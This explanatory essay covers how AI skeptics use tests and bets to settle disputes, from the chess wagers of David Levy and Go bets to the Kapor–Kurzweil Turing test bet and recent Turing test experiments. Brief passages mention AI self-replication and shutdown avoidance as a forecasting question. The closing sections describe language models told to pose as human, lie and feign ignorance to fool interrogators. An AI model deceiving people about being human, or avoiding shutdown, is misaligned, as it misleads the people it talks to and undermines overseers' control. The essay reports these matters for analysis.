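# Tests and bets set by AI skeptics as a way to settle disputes about AI progress

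## What a skeptic's test or bet is meant to settle

Critics of artificial intelligence have often turned their doubts into predictions that can be checked. Some publish a task and predict that a certain kind of AI will fail at it. Others bet money that AI will not reach a milestone by a given date. The practice goes back at least to the chess wagers of the 1960s. Many recent examples concern language models, which are AI systems that developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions. The aim is to move the dispute from a contested word, such as "understanding" or "intelligence", to an event that both sides will recognize.

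Suppose two people watch a language model answer questions about a short story well. The optimist concludes that the model understood the story. The skeptic thinks it has absorbed so many stories, and so much discussion of them, that it can give plausible answers without following this one. More good answers won't settle the disagreement, because both people can already explain them. So the skeptic sets a test in advance, which is to change one fact on the first page of a story written that morning and ask the model which later scenes no longer make sense. If the model gets those right, the skeptic will concede that it can follow a story.

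Researchers divide in much the same way. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of people who work on language processing, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. The question had 480 respondents, according to Mitchell and Krakauer's *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022). Much stronger systems have not ended the argument. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*. According to Johnson's article for the University of California, they set aside any single definitive test and considered increasingly demanding evidence, from adequate conversation through olympiad gold medals to revolutionary discoveries. They judged that the leading models already meet the first two levels. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in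 *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this confuses high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. The two groups were judging the same systems but had not agreed beforehand which results would count.

### The AI effect

Without such an agreement, an old complaint comes up that whatever machines master stops counting as intelligence. This is usually called the AI effect. In the *CV* on his website, the computer scientist Larry Tesler says that in about 1970 he said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", and that people misquote him as defining artificial intelligence as whatever hasn't been done yet. His original remark is about how people define themselves. Chess, once treated as a proxy for thinking, is the standard example of the effect. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts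 how chess suddenly mattered less once IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Changing a test after AI passes it can be read more charitably. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, points out that engineers keep finding ways to do a task without full-fledged intelligence, and that people then stop regarding it as an AI problem. On that account, people learned that playing chess didn't require such intelligence. Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more*, defends such changes on similar grounds, arguing that it makes no sense in science to fix one benchmark for an empirical question permanently, because better theories require more sensitive instruments. Chen and colleagues are less sympathetic, and regard a hypothesis as dogma if it always predicts failure just beyond the latest success.

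Both descriptions can fit the same change of mind, and someone who hears about the change only afterwards has no good way to choose between them. A prediction made in advance helps. The skeptic can still revise it, but the revision is dated, and anyone can compare the new claim with the old one.

### Three ways to commit

One way to make the commitment is to publish a challenge problem that anyone may attempt. This is a task described in advance as something a given kind of AI cannot do, or could do only if it had a stated ability. One example is the Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs common sense to resolve. *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (2025) lists them as defeated at 90% accuracy. Another is ARC, a set of grid puzzles from François Chollet (2019), who argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that the field needed a precise, quantitative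 measure of its goal. An open test attracts many competitors, but it often has no deadline, so it can stand unbeaten for years without proving anyone right.

A two-party wager adds an opponent, a date and a stake. It also needs resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide who has won. Having an opponent helps here, because each side has a reason to look for loopholes in the other's wording before signing. Some wagers end early because a bettor publicly concedes, which may happen before anything has met the written criteria.

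The remaining form is a dated public prediction, in which one person says what will or won't have happened by a certain year and risks only their reputation. It is the easiest form to make and the easiest to leave vague, because no opponent is pressing for definitions. Long Bets, a website for public predictions and wagers, lets anyone challenge a posted prediction by offering a counter-argument under their real name. The challenge becomes a bet once the predictor accepts the challenger and the two agree on stakes.

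### When a result can change minds

How far a result should move anyone follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A horse with 7-to-5 odds of winning, to borrow an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), has a 7/12 chance. For the claim that an AI has some ability, the rule reads:

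odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if the AI has the ability ÷ probability of the result if it lacks it)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. When it equals 1, the result was equally likely under both hypotheses, so nobody has a reason to change their mind.

In the earlier example of the two people and the altered story, the optimist starts out 60% confident that the model understands stories, and the skeptic 10%. If they agree that a model with real understanding would pass the test 90% of the time, and a model without it only 5% of the time, a pass multiplies each person's odds by 90/5, or 18. The skeptic goes from odds of 1:9 to 18:9, which is a probability of 67%. The optimist goes from 3:2 to 54:2, or 96%. They still differ, but both now think the model probably understands stories.

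Suppose they had settled for an easier test, a multiple-choice quiz about the plot. A model with understanding still passes 90% of the time, but a model without it passes 60% of the time by picking likely-sounding answers. The likelihood ratio for a pass drops to 1.5.

| | Optimist | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 60% | 10% |
| Altered story, model passes | 96% | 67% |
| Altered story, model fails | 14% | 1% |
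| Plot quiz, model passes | 69% | 14% |
| Plot quiz, model fails | 27% | 3% |

After the system passes the quiz, the skeptic's estimate has barely changed, and the gap between the two estimates has grown slightly, from 50 points to about 55. Both people updated correctly. A proxy is a measurable task that stands in for a broader ability, and the quiz is a poor one. A benchmark's name can hide this weakness. Mitchell and Krakauer observe that names such as "reading comprehension" and "commonsense reasoning" imply that a system needs humanlike understanding to do well.

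The disputants can check whether a test is useful before running it by each writing down the probability of a pass. Using the numbers above, the optimist would give a 56% chance of a pass on the altered story and the skeptic 13.5%. For the quiz, they would give 78% and 63%. If they disagreed about the model but agreed on the pass rates, identical predictions would mean that the likelihood ratio was 1, so no result could bring them closer.

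The agreement on pass rates matters a great deal. Suppose the skeptic privately thinks that a model without understanding has a 60% chance of passing with the altered story too, while the optimist thinks it has a 5% chance. A pass will then be much stronger evidence of understanding to the optimist than to the skeptic. Many disputes after a model passes a famous test are of this kind. The main benefit of naming a task in advance is that it gets the skeptic to state this probability before the result is known.

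Strong tests are hard to find even when both sides look for them in good faith. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues spent eight weeks in 2023 with 22 people who disagreed sharply about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They asked the participants for questions, mostly with answers due by 2030, that would shift their views the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by some 5%. Questions about progress in many ordinary AI capabilities were expected to narrow it even less. The researchers' explanation is that if one question could remove most of a disagreement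 in expectation, the two sides would probably disagree less already. This also applies to disputes over a single ability, though those should be easier to settle.

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars who had designed experiments together with their scientific opponents. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theory, though they often came away with a more nuanced understanding of the problem. All of their projects had led to publication or were nearing completion, so the sample probably makes the method look more successful than it is.

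### Failing a test and passing it

In the table, failing the quiz cuts the odds to a quarter, while passing raises them by only half, so a failure changes them more. The difference between necessary and sufficient conditions explains this, and it decides many arguments about moved goalposts. The claim that an AI that fails a test lacks the ability makes passing a *necessary* condition, and it holds if systems with the ability almost always pass. The claim that an AI that passes has the ability makes passing a *sufficient* condition, and it holds if systems without the ability almost never pass. Either claim can be true without the other.

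Failing a test can show that an ability is missing even if passing would not prove that it is present. Someone who cannot order lunch in French is not fluent, but a tourist who can may have memorized one sentence. A skeptic can consistently hold the same view of a challenge problem, saying that today's models lack common sense because they fail it, but that a later model that passes may have found a shortcut. A skeptic who said that no machine could pass without common sense made a stronger claim, and when a machine passes, must either grant that it has common sense or admit to having been wrong about the test. Onlookers tend to hear the stronger claim whichever one the skeptic made. If either skeptic also predicted that the machine would fail, that prediction was still wrong.

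Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that inferring general intelligence from a passed test is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A system with general intelligence would pass, but a system may also pass for some other reason. His example is a checkerboard with two opposite corners of the same color cut off, where the problem is to decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer could try every arrangement and report that none works. A person might reach the same answer by noticing that each domino covers one square of each color, while the board now has more squares of one color than the other. The person's method works at once on a larger board, whereas the computer would have to start its search over. A judge who sees only the answer cannot tell which method produced it.

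Roitblat is right that a pass does not prove the ability, but he goes too far if he means that it is no evidence at all. A pass is evidence of the ability to the extent that other ways of producing the answer would probably have failed. The answers alone would be quite informative if the test covered twenty boards of different sizes, the largest far too big to search.

Much of the work of designing a test is ruling out other explanations for the result. A model can pass from memory if its training data contains test items or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. Testers guard against this with a private test set, which they keep from developers so that nobody can train on it. When a model fails a task it could do, the cause is often the harness, the software around the model that controls what it sees, remembers and can use during a test. For example, a model may fail a visual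 puzzle because the harness delivers the picture as a long string of digits. Results also depend on how long a model has to think, so they differ for reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Its authors may then issue a successor test, a harder one made after systems have passed or nearly passed the last. The successor may be the sharper instrument Pinker has in mind, or it may be another instance of the AI effect. It helps to check whether the authors also said what they learned from systems' success on the old test.

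### What stakes reveal about belief

The odds in a bet seem to show how confident the bettor is. Someone who risks *a* to win *b* breaks even, on average, if the chance of winning is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Staking 10 to win 1 therefore makes sense if the chance is above 10/11, or about 91%, and staking 3 to win 1 makes sense if it is above 75%. Some bettors state the implied probability themselves. For example, *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* sets $5,000 against $25,000 and gives an implied probability of 16.67%.

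The odds of a bet set a different minimum confidence for each side. A person who stakes 10 to win 1 that AI will reach a milestone should be at least 91% sure of it, and may be 99% sure. The opponent needs only a 9% chance that AI falls short. Even someone who thought the milestone 85% likely could take the skeptical side, so taking that side is very weak evidence of skepticism. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage therefore warn readers not to infer the skeptic's beliefs from their 10:1 odds.

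Delay also changes the minimum confidence that accepting a bet implies. *Long bets by confidence level* works through a ten-year wager on the Long Bets site, where both sides put up equal amounts and the winner's chosen charity receives the stakes plus half the investment income. With $1,000 a side and a 7% return, the charity gets about $2,967. Without a bet, $1,000 invested for charity would grow to about $1,967. Despite the equal stakes, a bettor therefore needs to be about 66% confident of winning to expect the bet to raise more for their charity than investing the money would.

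People also bet for reasons that have little to do with probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* discusses the classical proposal to define a person's degree of belief as the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet, and lists the difficulties with it. People may quote different prices for buying and selling. They may misrepresent their opinion on purpose, and a public figure who gains attention from a bold wager has a motive to do so. A thousand dollars means more to a poor bettor than to a rich one, but if the stakes are small enough to remove that problem, people may not bother to think. The event that triggers the payoff can also make it worthless. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended.

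Declining a bet is even harder to interpret. The usual argument, as given on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a culture of betting, is that a person offered a bet should either take it or revise the belief that made it look attractive. Exceptions are allowed, such as when the person doubts that the other party will pay. A skeptic may also decline because they dislike the resolution criteria or have no money to lock up for a decade.

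## Wagers on chess and Go, 1968 to 2012

The first well-known bets on AI were about chess, and they stemmed from an optimistic forecast. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, compared the forecast with existing programs and wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess." The program that Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice.

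### Dreyfus and Mac Hack

Dreyfus also argued that the programs were bad for a reason. The number of possible lines of play in chess multiplies with every move, so a program has to discard most of them and judge the positions it does reach. Whether a piece is in danger, for example, depends on who is ahead, who is attacking and whether a forced mate is coming, and some of those things depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A human player leaves such notions vague and makes them only as precise as the current move requires. He thought a digital computer needs definite ones, so it must either use crude definitions and play crudely, or reason in a circle. He therefore put chess and Go among the activities that digital computers could manage "to only a small extent", and wrote that the boundary of what they could do "is near", without giving a date or a standard of play.

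In 1967 the AI researcher Seymour Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. Papert writes in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that the newsletter SIGART printed the game with only a phrase from Dreyfus's 1965 paper as comment, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been misquoted, because he had been stating a fact and not making a prediction.

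Dreyfus had a point about the wording. The newsletter had dropped the word "Still", which ties the sentence to 1965. Later retellings have been less exact. *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, says Dreyfus asserted that no program could defeat even a ten-year-old, but he wrote only that one program had lost to a ten-year-old.

Papert had a better objection than the newsletter's. Dreyfus had also written that "significant developments" in areas like chess would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer. If Dreyfus said Mac Hack was not significant because it was far from being world champion, he was no longer contradicting researchers who hoped only for ordinary human ability. If he said it was significant, his way of locating the boundary had failed its first test. He had never said what level of play would count, so nobody could hold him to either answer. Papert also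 complained that Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do, and this question turned out to matter most.

The loss did not change Dreyfus's view. Fourteen years after Simon's forecast, he conceded that Mac Hack "did in fact beat the author", calling himself a rank amateur. He added that the program had lost every tournament game for two years and seemed to have stopped improving, which he thought was to be expected given the limits of digital computers. He kept the passage in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992). A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found the admission a trifle graceless. But Dreyfus was right about Simon's deadline, since the ten years had passed and he rated the best computer a class C amateur.

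### Levy's bet

David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, made a bet with clearer terms. In August 1968, at a party in Edinburgh during a workshop on machine intelligence, he beat John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher from Stanford, in a friendly game. McCarthy said that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy had easily beaten one of the existing programs a few weeks earlier and thought the idea was nonsense. He recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006) that he offered to bet £500, when he was earning £895 a year. Their host, Donald Michie, who ran the university's machine intelligence department, asked to take half of McCarthy's side of the bet. They shook hands on it and never wrote anything down. Levy would win if no program had beaten him by the end of August 1978.

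Papert joined the bet later, at what Levy thinks was the next year's workshop. He offered to bet on five years instead of ten, but Levy told him that would be unfair to Papert, and they bet £250 on the original terms. Ed Kozdrowicki, who worked on a chess program called COKO, bet Levy another £250. Around 1974 Michie telephoned to double his own stake, which brought the total to £1,250. Michie planned to get involved in chess programming and made a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program Michie had helped to develop.

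A serious match was not worthwhile until 1977, when Chess 4.5, a program by David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University, began winning tournaments against people. Michie invited Levy to play it in Pittsburgh that April. Carnegie-Mellon University's press release, *Chess match* (1977), gives the program a rating of 2070 against Levy's 2375, and quotes Hans Berliner, a chess master and computer scientist, as putting the computer's odds at about one in ten. Only Levy was entitled to a rematch if he lost or tied. He won the first game, so there was no need for a second.

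The deciding six-game match took place in Toronto in August 1978, against the improved Chess 4.7. Levy sat in a soundproof glass booth in a tuxedo. He planned to check for traps a few moves deep, which was as far as the program could search, and otherwise to make quiet moves whose purpose would emerge much later. He overdid this in the first game and nearly lost, but drew. He won the next two comfortably. In the fourth, out of curiosity, he tried a sharp, unsound opening and lost ("the program just killed me"). He then returned to his plan and won the fifth game, taking the match by 3.5 to 1.5. By the standard formula, that score corresponds to a rating gap of about 150 points. Levy told the Computer History Museum that the true gap was at least 200, because he had lost the fourth game by experimenting.

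McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid graciously, but Kozdrowicki never paid. Levy then bet the computing author Dan McCracken another $1,000 that no program would beat him in the next five years, and won by beating Cray Blitz, the reigning computer champion. He stopped betting after this because he could see that the programs were becoming serious opponents. To keep programmers trying to beat him, he offered $1,000 to the first team whose program beat him in a match, and the magazine *Omni* added $4,000. Deep Thought, built at Carnegie Mellon, beat him four games to none in London at the end of 1989.

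### Tromp's bet

In 1997 Darren Cook, a software developer, asked Go programmers and others when a program would reach 1-dan, or shodan, the lowest expert amateur rank. In reply, John Tromp, a Dutch player one rank below that, wondered whether people would be so optimistic with $1,000 at stake. He offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted.

Programs improved slowly for most of that time. Many relied on hand-written knowledge about good moves, and faster processors hardly helped them. As the tournament director recounts on computer-go.info, this changed in 2006, when Kocsis and Szepesvári published *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* and a French team was developing a closely related method. The family of methods is called Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays thousands of partly random games, or playouts, from the current position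 to the end. A half-finished Go position is very hard to evaluate, but a finished one is easy to score. After each playout the program updates its record of how often each move led to a win, and it keeps returning to the moves that look best. In Kocsis and Szepesvári's version, it next tries the move with the highest value of

share of playouts won + *c* × √(ln *N* ÷ *n*)

Here *N* is the number of playouts so far from the position, *n* is the number that began with this move, and the constant *c* sets how much the program explores. If *c* = 1 and there are two moves, one with 55 wins in 100 playouts and one with 5 wins in 10, the first scores about 0.77 and the second about 1.19. The program therefore tries the second move next, because it has had fewer playouts. The same rule applies to replies further down the tree. More computing time allows more playouts and better estimates, so faster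 hardware now made programs stronger.

As the deadline approached, Cook and Tromp had to settle much that the 1997 wording had left open. They cut the match to seven games and lengthened the time limit from 40 minutes a side to 90. Cook was allowed any hardware he could bring to the playing site, which might have meant a laptop or a rack of servers, but he took it to mean what "a serious computer nerd might have at home". They eventually agreed that he would use a machine in the room for the first two games and could connect to a remote one after that. Ten days before the match, he had still not chosen a program.

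He used Many Faces of Go, and Tromp beat it 4–0 on December 28 and 29, 2010. It was probably not the strongest program. Zen's author had declined to take part, although the tournament director judged from Zen's rating on the Go server KGS that it should have been able to beat Tromp. Tromp did play Zen over the internet in January 2012, in a best-of-five rerun of the bet. The American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012) announced the match while it was under way. Tromp lost three games to one, a little over a year after the bet's deadline. The bet had been about any program, but in practice it tested only those whose authors were willing to take part.

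### What the matches could settle

These bets were easier to settle than most arguments about AI because the rules of chess and Go determine who has won. That is presumably why nobody disputed the result of a bet made with a handshake at a party, which ran for ten years and involved four opponents, though one debt went unpaid. Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil, who later bet on whether a machine would pass for human in conversation, had to invent their own rules.

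The rules of chess did not settle what counted as beating Levy. McCarthy had predicted a program that could beat him, and Chess 4.7 won the fourth game at Toronto, just before the deadline. McCarthy might have claimed the money on a literal reading, but the bettors evidently treated the whole match as the test, as in the 1977 press release.

The human opponent's strength could also change. Levy became an International Master the year after he made the bet, and he had long retired from competition when Deep Thought beat him. He says the program was stronger than he had been at his best. Tromp rose two ranks between 1997 and 2010, so the programs had to meet a higher standard than the one he had named. A person can also study a particular program. The results list on computer-go.info includes a weak amateur who, in 1998, gave the program HandTalk a 20-stone head start and still won, after playing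 many games to find its weaknesses. Levy's plan for Toronto was a milder example of this. A match against a well-prepared human tests how well a program holds up against someone looking for its faults, which is fair but harder for the program than its rating suggests.

The bets did not settle whether skill at a game shows intelligence. When McCarthy sent his check in 1978, he wrote that he didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy. He regretted that the real progress had come from brute force, from programs that thought in a fairly dumb way but examined an enormous number of positions. The terms of the bet did not restrict how the program played, so McCarthy would have collected if Chess 4.7 had won in Toronto, even though its win would not have supported the belief that led him to bet.

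*Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) describes a programmer's similar disappointment with Go. He had hoped that nobody could build a strong Go program without first working out how people think, and was sorry that Zen had become strong by playing out random games. Readers pointed out that Zen also contained a good deal of hand-coded Go knowledge. Another reader argued that games like chess and Go interest people precisely because ordinary human thinking is bad at them, so we learn little about that thinking from a program that masters them. This seems right to me, at least for chess, where the winning programs could only play chess.

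### Dates and limits

Dreyfus claimed there was a limit, while Levy and Tromp bet on dates, and winning a bet of that kind is weak evidence of a limit. Suppose that in 1968 an onlooker had thought it equally likely that a program would beat Levy within ten years, that one would do so later, and that none ever would. Levy's win in 1978 ruled out the first possibility and raised the probability of the other two from a third to a half each. "Never" became more probable, but it was still only as likely as "later", because Levy was certain to win the bet in either case. To tell them apart, the onlooker would have had to watch how fast the programs were improving.

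In 1973, in a passage reproduced by the book-trading site PaperBackSwap, Levy wrote that he would win his bet in 1978 and would still win if it were extended by ten years. He was right on both counts, the second by little more than a year. He also speculated that no program would become an International Master before the turn of the century and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, but Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Levy's reason had been "the lack of conceptual progress over more than two decades", and he may well have been right about that, but programs could improve without new concepts. Carnegie-Mellon University said in 1977 that the essential methods of Chess 4.5 had been known for years, and credited its strength to careful refinement and a very fast computer.

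Dreyfus's argument failed at much the same point. He had assumed that a program with crude definitions of things like danger would play crudely. But a program that searched deeply enough could play well with such definitions, because it could follow a threat for many moves and calculate the outcome. Dreyfus may have been right about how people play chess, but he had also drawn a conclusion about what digital computers could do. The optimists were wrong about dates. Simon's ten-year forecast took forty years to come true, and Papert, who had seen the weakness in Dreyfus's reasoning, lost £250 on a bet that he had wanted to run for half as long.

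As late as 1984, a panel of experts at a computing conference could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human chess player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. In Go the gap closed faster. Less than four years after Tromp lost to Zen, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui 5–0, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Tromp had never said that this couldn't happen. Levy had changed his mind well before he lost, and he predicted that Deep Thought would win their match 4–0.

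## The Kapor–Kurzweil bet on the Turing test

Most attempts to write rules for a conversation contest start from the imitation game, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. In its first form, a man and a woman answer an interrogator's typed questions, the man pretends to be a woman, and the interrogator tries to tell which is which. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was a forecast and never part of the criterion. People have often confused the two.

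### The two arguments

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil challenged him, and their bet became the first on the Long Bets site, which the Long Now Foundation runs. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

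Kapor's argument in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), printed beside Kurzweil's, is mostly about experience. He argued that people know far more about their bodies, senses and feelings than anyone has written down. A machine that learned by scanning books would therefore miss the most important part of human knowledge, and a smart judge could expose it by asking about that part. Kapor could imagine a computer getting a perfect SAT score, but he thought it much less likely that one could match human imagination across everything people talk about.

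Kurzweil replied that ordinary chips would reach the brain's capacity before 2020. He estimated that capacity at about 20 million billion operations per second (a hundred billion neurons, a thousand connections each, 200 operations per connection). He also expected scanning to reveal the brain's principles of operation well within thirty years. Engineers could then build a machine on the same principles and educate it, partly by having it read everything. He held that no set of tricks simpler than human-level intelligence could get a machine through a properly designed test. He therefore treated passing as a sufficient condition for human-level intelligence, which made his argument depend heavily on the test's design.

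### The terms

The two men spent months negotiating the rules, which Kurzweil (2002) set out in full in *A wager on the Turing test*. A committee of three runs the test. Kapor and Kurzweil each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose the third. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation picks someone with a middle-ground position. The committee then appoints three judges and three human foils, who compete against the machine. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation.

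Each judge interviews all four candidates by text message for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews per trial. The foils and the machine try to seem human, and any of them may invent a life story. Each judge then decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

Kurzweil wins if a machine meets two conditions before the end of 2029. At least two of the three judges must call it human, and its median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the foils. For example, a machine ranked 2, 3 and 4 has a median of 3, so it would pass the ranking test against foils with medians of 4, 2 and 1. The ranking test guards against lenient judges, because a judge who calls every candidate human must still rank them.

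The rules require at least three trials per session but don't specify how many the machine must pass. Suppose a machine imitates humans so well that the judges rank the candidates at random, and each judge calls only the bottom-ranked candidate a machine. It would pass any one trial with probability 9/16, or about 56%, because it must in effect finish in the top two of four, with ties counting in its favor. Over three trials, it would win the bet for Kurzweil 92% of the time if one pass is enough, 59% if it needs two, and 18% if it needs all three. The committee has the power to write the detailed procedures, so it would be wise to settle the number before anyone has seen a result.

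To exclude cyborgs, the bet's terms define a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machine intelligence, including through an external computer. Read literally, this definition might now rule out a human foil who thinks through problems with a chatbot.

### The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

Kapor and Kurzweil were trying to avoid the problems of looser tests. In 1990 the American inventor Hugh Loebner launched an annual contest and pledged $100,000 and a solid gold medal for the first program that could fool people into thinking it was human. No program ever won that prize, but each year the most humanlike entry received a smaller one. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called the contest a publicity stunt. Entrants relied on tricks dating back to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, such as repeating the judge's statement with a few words changed. According to *No, the Turing Test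 has not been passed* (2014), some also had their programs imitate people who could be excused for strange answers.

One such program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. After it competed in a June 2014 contest at the Royal Society in London, the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that it was the first program to pass the test. It had convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute chats, according to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reports that the organizers had set the pass mark at 30%. They had evidently mistaken Turing's forecast for his criterion for passing.

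People wrote to Kurzweil to congratulate him on winning the bet, but he declined to claim victory. Kurzweil (2014), in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, objected that posing as a child with poor English amounts to restricting the conversation, and that five minutes is short enough to fool naive judges. When he talked to the program himself, he told it that he lived in the capital of the United States, and it kept asking where he lived. When he asked how many marbles two and two make, it answered that it had forgotten the exact number.

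The bet's voting rule alone would only partly have guarded against a program like Goostman, because a program that fools each judge a third of the time has about a 26% chance of fooling at least two of the three. But Goostman was very unlikely to have kept up that rate for two hours, with judges who then had to rank it against three adults.

### Jones and Bergen's three-party test

Language models have done much better under stricter conditions. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report experiments they first released in 2025. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at once on a split screen for five minutes, then chose which was the person. The interrogators and the people they chatted with were 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 paid participants from the website Prolific, who played 1,023 games.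 Interrogators who can't tell the difference should pick the machine as the person half the time.

Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. Both models were told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When the instructions gave them some background facts and told them only to convince the interrogator that they were human, GPT-4.5's rate fell to 36% and LLaMa's to 38%. The rate for ELIZA, which the researchers included to check that interrogators were paying attention, was 23%.

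In a later round on Prolific with fifteen-minute games, interrogators chose GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, as the human 59% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Finnish experiment, also suggests that judges struggle to tell humans from machines, though it had only 36 games. The researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder, but judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3.

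| | Kapor–Kurzweil terms | Reading, 2014 | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of chat | 2 hours per candidate | 5 minutes | 5 or 15 minutes, with both candidates at once |
| Judges | 3, whom the committee picks | 30 | Students and paid online participants |
| Pass mark | 2 of 3 judges, plus the ranking test | 30% of judges | Interrogators do no better than chance |

The difference in length probably matters most. The fairest comparison is LLaMa, which used the same character in both rounds on Prolific. Its rate fell from 65% in five-minute games to 56% in fifteen-minute ones. A drop of that size could be chance, but ELIZA's rate fell too, from 27% to 17%. Two hours is eight times as long as fifteen minutes, and the judge would spend all of it on one candidate. The bet's judges might also be harder to fool, since Kapor or his delegate has a say in choosing them. Jones and Bergen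 suggest tests lasting hours, with experts, incentives and practice. Their result is not a pass under the bet's terms, but it makes one much more plausible than it looked in 2014.

### Where the bet stands

The bet remains undecided in late 2026. In September, Kurzweil still held to his forecast of 2029, according to the Hungarian news site ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*. Forecasters have favored him, though these figures predate this year's models. In July 2025, traders put his chance at 60% in the Manifold prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which pays out only on the Long Now Foundation's announcement. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* stood at 85% in late October 2025, with 525 forecasters.

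These forecasts depend on people organizing an event as well as on what machines can do. Any committee member may call for an early session but must find the money for it. Somebody also has to supply a machine that will play, which was a difficulty in Tromp's Go bet too.

### Failing by knowing too much

Kapor and Kurzweil planned for a machine that fell short of people, but by 2025 a machine could also give itself away by exceeding them. One of the most reliable reasons that interrogators gave Jones and Bergen for their verdicts was that a witness didn't know something any AI should know, so a model has to feign ignorance to pass. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making the mistakes a human would make. The test score is also a poor measure of intelligence, because GPT-4o without a character to play did no better than ELIZA, a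 program some sixty years older that understands nothing. Some interrogators judged ELIZA human because they thought an AI would never be so rude.

The other obstacle is that the machine has to lie. Kurzweil saw in 2002 that it would need a fictional past, and thought this would make its task harder than the foils'. But the bet also depends on the developer wanting the machine to lie. Companies now generally train their assistants to admit to being AI, and an assistant that does so fails at once, however capable it is. A short set of instructions was enough to make the models in San Diego pretend to be human, and anyone can download LLaMa and retrain it, so this is a smaller problem for the bet than it may appear. Still, a model may fail because of its developer's policy rather than a lack of ability.

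The terms let Kapor and Kurzweil change a rule by agreement if it conflicts with Turing's intent of detecting human-level intelligence. Failing a machine for being too good at arithmetic arguably conflicts with that intent, but Kapor would have to agree to a change that helps Kurzweil.

### Letter and spirit

Kapor is ahead so far under the bet's literal terms. He and Kurzweil chose two-hour interviews because short ones are easy to pass. Kurzweil used that reasoning to dismiss Goostman, so he can hardly drop it for a five-minute result that suits him better. A trader commenting on *AGI When?*, a prediction market whose criteria require tests of at least two hours, sensibly argued that the San Diego result didn't qualify but was strong evidence that a full pass was possible or would be very soon.

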